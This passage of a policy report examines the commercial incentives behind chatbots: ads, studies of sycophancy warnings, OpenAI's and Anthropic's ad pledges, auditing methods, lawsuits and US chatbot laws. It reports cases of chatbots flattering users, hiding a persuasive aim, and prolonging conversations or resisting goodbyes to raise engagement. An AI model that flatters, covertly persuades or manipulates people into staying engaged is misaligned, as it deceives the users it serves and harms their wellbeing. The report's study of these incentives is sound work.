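More specific disclosure may work better. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), British participants talked to a chatbot that argued for an assigned position while hiding its aim. The chatbot was less persuasive when participants first saw a card quoting its instructions, including the position it would take and the order to conceal its purpose. A "Sponsored" label gives people much less information about the chatbot's aim, but the two experiments also covered different subjects, which could also explain the different results. Few companies would volunteer to print such instructions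 above a conversation.

### Whether people leave

Distrust restrains a company only if people use the product less, cancel, or complain loudly enough for the company to notice. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people took part in an experiment with a flattering chatbot. Those who saw a label warning that it was sycophantic said they were less likely to return, but only by 0.15 standard deviations, which would put the average person in that group at about the 44th percentile of those who saw no warning. The label barely changed how much the chatbot's advice influenced people, and they felt just as understood and cared for.

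Surveys also suggest that ads irritate more users than they drive away. Fortune (2026) cites a poll in which 41% of American adults called AI ads intrusive and another 33% said it depended on how the ads were personalized. *Monetizing Intelligence* cites a survey of 1,000 American users by the market research company Zappi, in which 27% said ads would make them less willing to use personalization. Someone who turns personalization off may use the chatbot as often as before, but the company loses information it could use to choose ads.

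There is no good public measurement of how many people switch chatbots because of ads. The drop in unpaid visits from ChatGPT to shops after ads arrived doesn't show that anyone left. Habit, stored memories and the possibility that a rival also carries ads make leaving less likely. Complaints may restrain companies faster than switching does. OpenAI withdrew the HH update within days, long before a gradual loss of users could have shown up in its monthly figures.

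Users are less likely to complain about chatbot behavior that is bad for them if they like it. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the Virginia legislature's commission on technology and science, describes an experiment with 3,000 people. Those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, and talking to other people felt like more effort afterwards. If that effect lasts, a flattering chatbot could become more attractive to users because it makes talking to people less appealing.

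Cheaper computing can both weaken and strengthen a company's incentive to keep users' trust. Suppose an unnecessary message earns 0.1 cents from ads and costs 0.05 cents to serve, and a user who stays is worth $10. The message loses money if it drives away more than one user in 20,000. If computing were free, that limit would rise to one in 10,000. But cheaper computing also makes each remaining user more valuable, and if that value rose to $20, the limit would return to one in 20,000. Trust can therefore remain a strong restraint on tactics that annoy people, but it does little to deter tactics they enjoy or don't notice.

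### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

When OpenAI announced its plans for advertising in January 2026, it stated as a principle that it doesn't optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. The promise was easy to keep then, because free conversations carried no ads and every extra minute cost OpenAI money. If the average free message began to make a profit, keeping the promise would mean giving up some of that profit.

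A company can also keep the promise while trying to get people to open the app every day, as OpenAI did in October 2025 when it set a goal of 5% more daily users. The promise doesn't rule out targets for ad revenue either, which might lengthen some conversations as a side effect.

The time-spent principle is less prominent in OpenAI's later announcement of the ad test. The page ends with a list of what "will always remain true": independent answers, private conversations and meaningful control for users. Time spent isn't on the list, and the section titled "Long-term value" is about making ads relevant. OpenAI has given the three listed principles a firmer public guarantee, though it hasn't necessarily dropped the one about time spent.

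In February 2026, Anthropic pledged to keep ads out of Claude. In *Claude is a space to think*, the company argues that even ads kept separate from the answers would give it a reason to increase how much time people spend with Claude and how often they return. It says that "the most useful AI interaction might be a short one". Anthropic also thinks advertising tends to spread once a company has built revenue targets around it.

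Anthropic gives the example of a user who has trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would consider stress, habits and the bedroom, while one with ads would also have to consider whether it could sell the user something. Anthropic adds that researchers don't yet understand well how the goals they give a model affect its behavior, so the effects of an advertising goal would be hard to predict.

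Anthropic's pledge rules out sponsored links beside conversations, advertisers' influence on answers, and product placements that users didn't ask for. Claude can still help people shop, and Anthropic wants it to handle whole purchases when the user starts the process. The company could revisit the policy, but says it would explain its reasons.

Anthropic's pledge to keep Claude ad-free was also an advertisement. Axios' *Anthropic pledges ad-free Claude, with a Super Bowl shot at ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the announcement accompanied a Super Bowl commercial aimed at rivals that put ads in their chatbots. According to Forrester, the campaign's tagline was "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." The commercial motive doesn't make the promise less believable, because Anthropic would look ridiculous if it introduced ads after spending money to tell the public that rivals' ads are a betrayal.

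A stronger objection is that a company without ads still has a reason to bring people back. Anthropic benefits when subscribers return often, as OpenAI did before it introduced ads. Anthropic treats frequent returns as a questionable goal in its own argument, but its pledge doesn't rule out pursuing them.

Cheaper computing makes an ad-free policy easier to keep. If a company had 50 million free users who each cost it $5 a year, it would need $250 million a year from other sources. If costs fell fivefold, it would need only $50 million. The same fall would make OpenAI's promise about time harder to keep, because longer conversations with ads would become more profitable.

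### What outsiders can check

Anyone can test Anthropic's pledge by using Claude, because a single sponsored link would break it. OpenAI's promise about time is much harder to test, because long conversations can also be useful. An outsider would need to know which measures OpenAI uses to choose between models, what happens when a version raises use but testers dislike it, and which targets affect employees' pay.

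Critics doubt that users should trust such promises. Schneier on Security notes that many ChatGPT users already believed its answers included paid placements before the ad test began, which suggests that OpenAI's assurances hadn't convinced them. JCOTS concludes that voluntary commitments by social media companies largely failed to prevent harm, and that much of the hard evidence came from whistleblowers, journalists and lawsuits. The same has been true of chatbots so far, since the public learned about HH's test results from employees who talked to reporters.

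JCOTS also gives the companies some credit, saying their recent safeguards for minors show that they recognize the dangers and that protections are technically feasible. For example, OpenAI estimates users' ages from their behavior, and Google doesn't let Gemini act as a companion to minors. But people JCOTS interviewed said some of these features don't work well for parents.

Qiu and Mei propose measuring hidden commercial influence by comparing how likely a chatbot is to recommend a product with and without a commercial intervention. They also want users or auditors to be able to detect the intervention and limit or reverse it. The same comparison could apply to engagement. A company would run the model with and without training on return rates, and an auditor would compare how often each version flatters people or invites another message. The company would have to cooperate, because only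 it has both versions.

Researchers can still test a chatbot's behavior without the company's help, as De Freitas and colleagues did by sending goodbye messages to companion apps. Suppose a chatbot ends 20% of its answers with a question, and an update raises this to 25%. About 1,100 answers from each version would usually be enough to detect the change. At GPT-6 Luna's list price, those 2,200 answers would cost less than 50 cents if they were short. Cheap computing helps auditors too, although the model available through the API may behave differently from the one in the app. Someone would also have to judge which questions were useful.

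### Lawsuits over design

Liability can deter a company from seeking engagement even if users are content and no one outside can see its internal targets. Families have sued both Character.AI and OpenAI over deaths by suicide. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, filed one of the first cases against OpenAI in August 2025. By that November, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits, according to JCOTS.

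More lawsuits followed in 2026. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. In October, the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI in San Francisco, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

States have also sued chatbot companies. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026, alleging that the company misled people about ChatGPT's clinical expertise. On October 14 the attorneys general of eight more states filed separate suits that share long identical passages. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that many of the claims resemble those Meta settled with states in August. Kentucky's January 2026 case against Character.AI targets engagement most directly, alleging that the company used deceptive and addictive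 design to hook minors.

These are allegations, and the newest cases will take years to resolve. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several families' suits, so no jury decided whether the chatbot's design was to blame in those cases. Character.AI's Chapter 11 bankruptcy filing in October complicates the remaining claims because such filings pause most private suits against a company. States can usually still enforce their consumer protection laws, but the threat of a large judgment is less of a deterrent to a company with little money left.

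Social media cases show that courts can hold companies responsible for how they design their products. JCOTS describes a California case in which Meta and YouTube were found liable for addictive design, and a $375 million verdict against Meta in New Mexico for misleading the public about safety. Meta earned that much from ads about every 14 hours in the second quarter of 2026, so it can easily afford one such verdict, but more than 1,400 school districts have also sued social media companies.

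A made-up example shows how liability could affect decisions about individual conversations. Suppose lawsuits cost OpenAI $100 million a year. Spread across the roughly 1.1 trillion messages a year that ChatGPT was receiving in August 2025, that is 0.009 cents per message. But if all the risk came from one message in a thousand, each of those would carry an expected cost of 9 cents, or 90 times what the average message earns from ads. A company that could identify such conversations would have a strong financial reason to redirect or end them, however cheap the computing, but liability would give it almost no reason to stop prolonging harmless small talk.

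### What the laws regulate

Lawmakers can restrict ads, particular features or the metrics a company pursues. The next table groups the main American laws and proposals by which of these they affect. The details of Senator Edward Markey's bill come from *Monetizing Intelligence*, and the rest come from JCOTS.

| Measure | Status | Main provisions relevant to engagement | Acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
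| California's SB 243 | Passed in 2025 | Companion chatbots need a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm; minors get break reminders every three hours | Features |
| State chatbot laws of 2026 | 16 signed by the end of July | Mostly disclosures and crisis protocols; some limit unpredictable rewards and manipulative design for minors | Features |
| Virginia's SB 796 | Held over for study | Large operators would have to identify emotional dependence and reduce its risks | Features and effects on users |
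| Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act | Introduced in March 2026 | Would ban chatbot ads to minors | Ads |
| KIDS Act | Passed by the US House | Would ban targeted ads that use minors' data and require break reminders for minors after three hours | Ads and features |
| GUARD Act | Introduced in the US Senate | Would bar minors from AI companions | Access |

None of these measures stops a company from setting a target for daily users or choosing the version of a model that people return to most. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry comes closest to examining such targets. In September 2025 the agency ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they make money from engagement, test companion chatbots and limit harm to young people. The inquiry can uncover internal evidence, but it doesn't impose new rules on design.

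SB 243 also requires companies to tell minors that they are talking to a machine, and many later bills contain similar provisions. In the experiment on warning labels, however, a basic AI disclosure did not change people's perceptions of the chatbot compared with no label. The disclosure may still help a child who is confused about what the chatbot is, though most adults probably already know.

The three-hour reminders have a similar weakness. Active users of Character.AI averaged about two hours a day, so a person could use such an app more than most people do and never see a reminder. The proposed Virginia bills would require a reminder every 30 minutes that the chatbot isn't human, which would at least interrupt an ordinary session.

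Rules for companion products may also miss much of the use that worries lawmakers. In a British survey cited by JCOTS, 78% of teenagers who use AI companions named ChatGPT as their preferred one. In another British study, only 5% of people who used AI for emotional support turned to chatbots sold for companionship. JCOTS warns that laws modeled on California's SB 243 could exempt mainstream chatbots. Several advocacy groups withdrew their support for SB 243 after lawmakers added exemptions at the industry's request.

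Most of the stricter rules protect only minors, partly because a White House executive order discourages states from passing burdensome AI laws but exempts child safety. Markey's bill would change little at OpenAI if the company's age prediction works, because OpenAI already withholds ads from users it believes are under 18. But the bill would prevent OpenAI from reversing that policy when young people's conversations became more profitable. A limit on adults' ads would affect far more revenue, though in the model by Ji and colleagues such a limit can either help users or deprive some of them of useful service.

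Restrictions on conversation itself may face constitutional challenges. Courts have yet to settle how far the First Amendment protects a chatbot's replies, or a user's right to receive them. Enforcement will also be difficult, since state attorneys general have limited staff and terms such as "reasonable efforts" are open to dispute. Virginia's Senate bill would allow fines of up to $50,000 per violation for each day of noncompliance. One violation that lasted all year could cost about $18 million, which would be serious for a small companion app but minor for OpenAI or Meta.

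Cheaper computing raises the profit from whatever a ban leaves out, though it doesn't weaken the ban itself. A company that can't show ads to minors may try harder to keep adults talking. Safety checks also become cheaper. Having GPT-6 Luna read the last 10,000 tokens of a conversation for signs of crisis or dependence would cost about 0.1 cents at list price, so a check every ten messages would cost 0.01 cents a message. JCOTS recommends that new laws protect adults as well as minors from the most severe harms, target design features, and require companies to disclose more about how their chatbots affect people. These disclosures would also give outsiders some of the evidence they need to judge promises about engagement.
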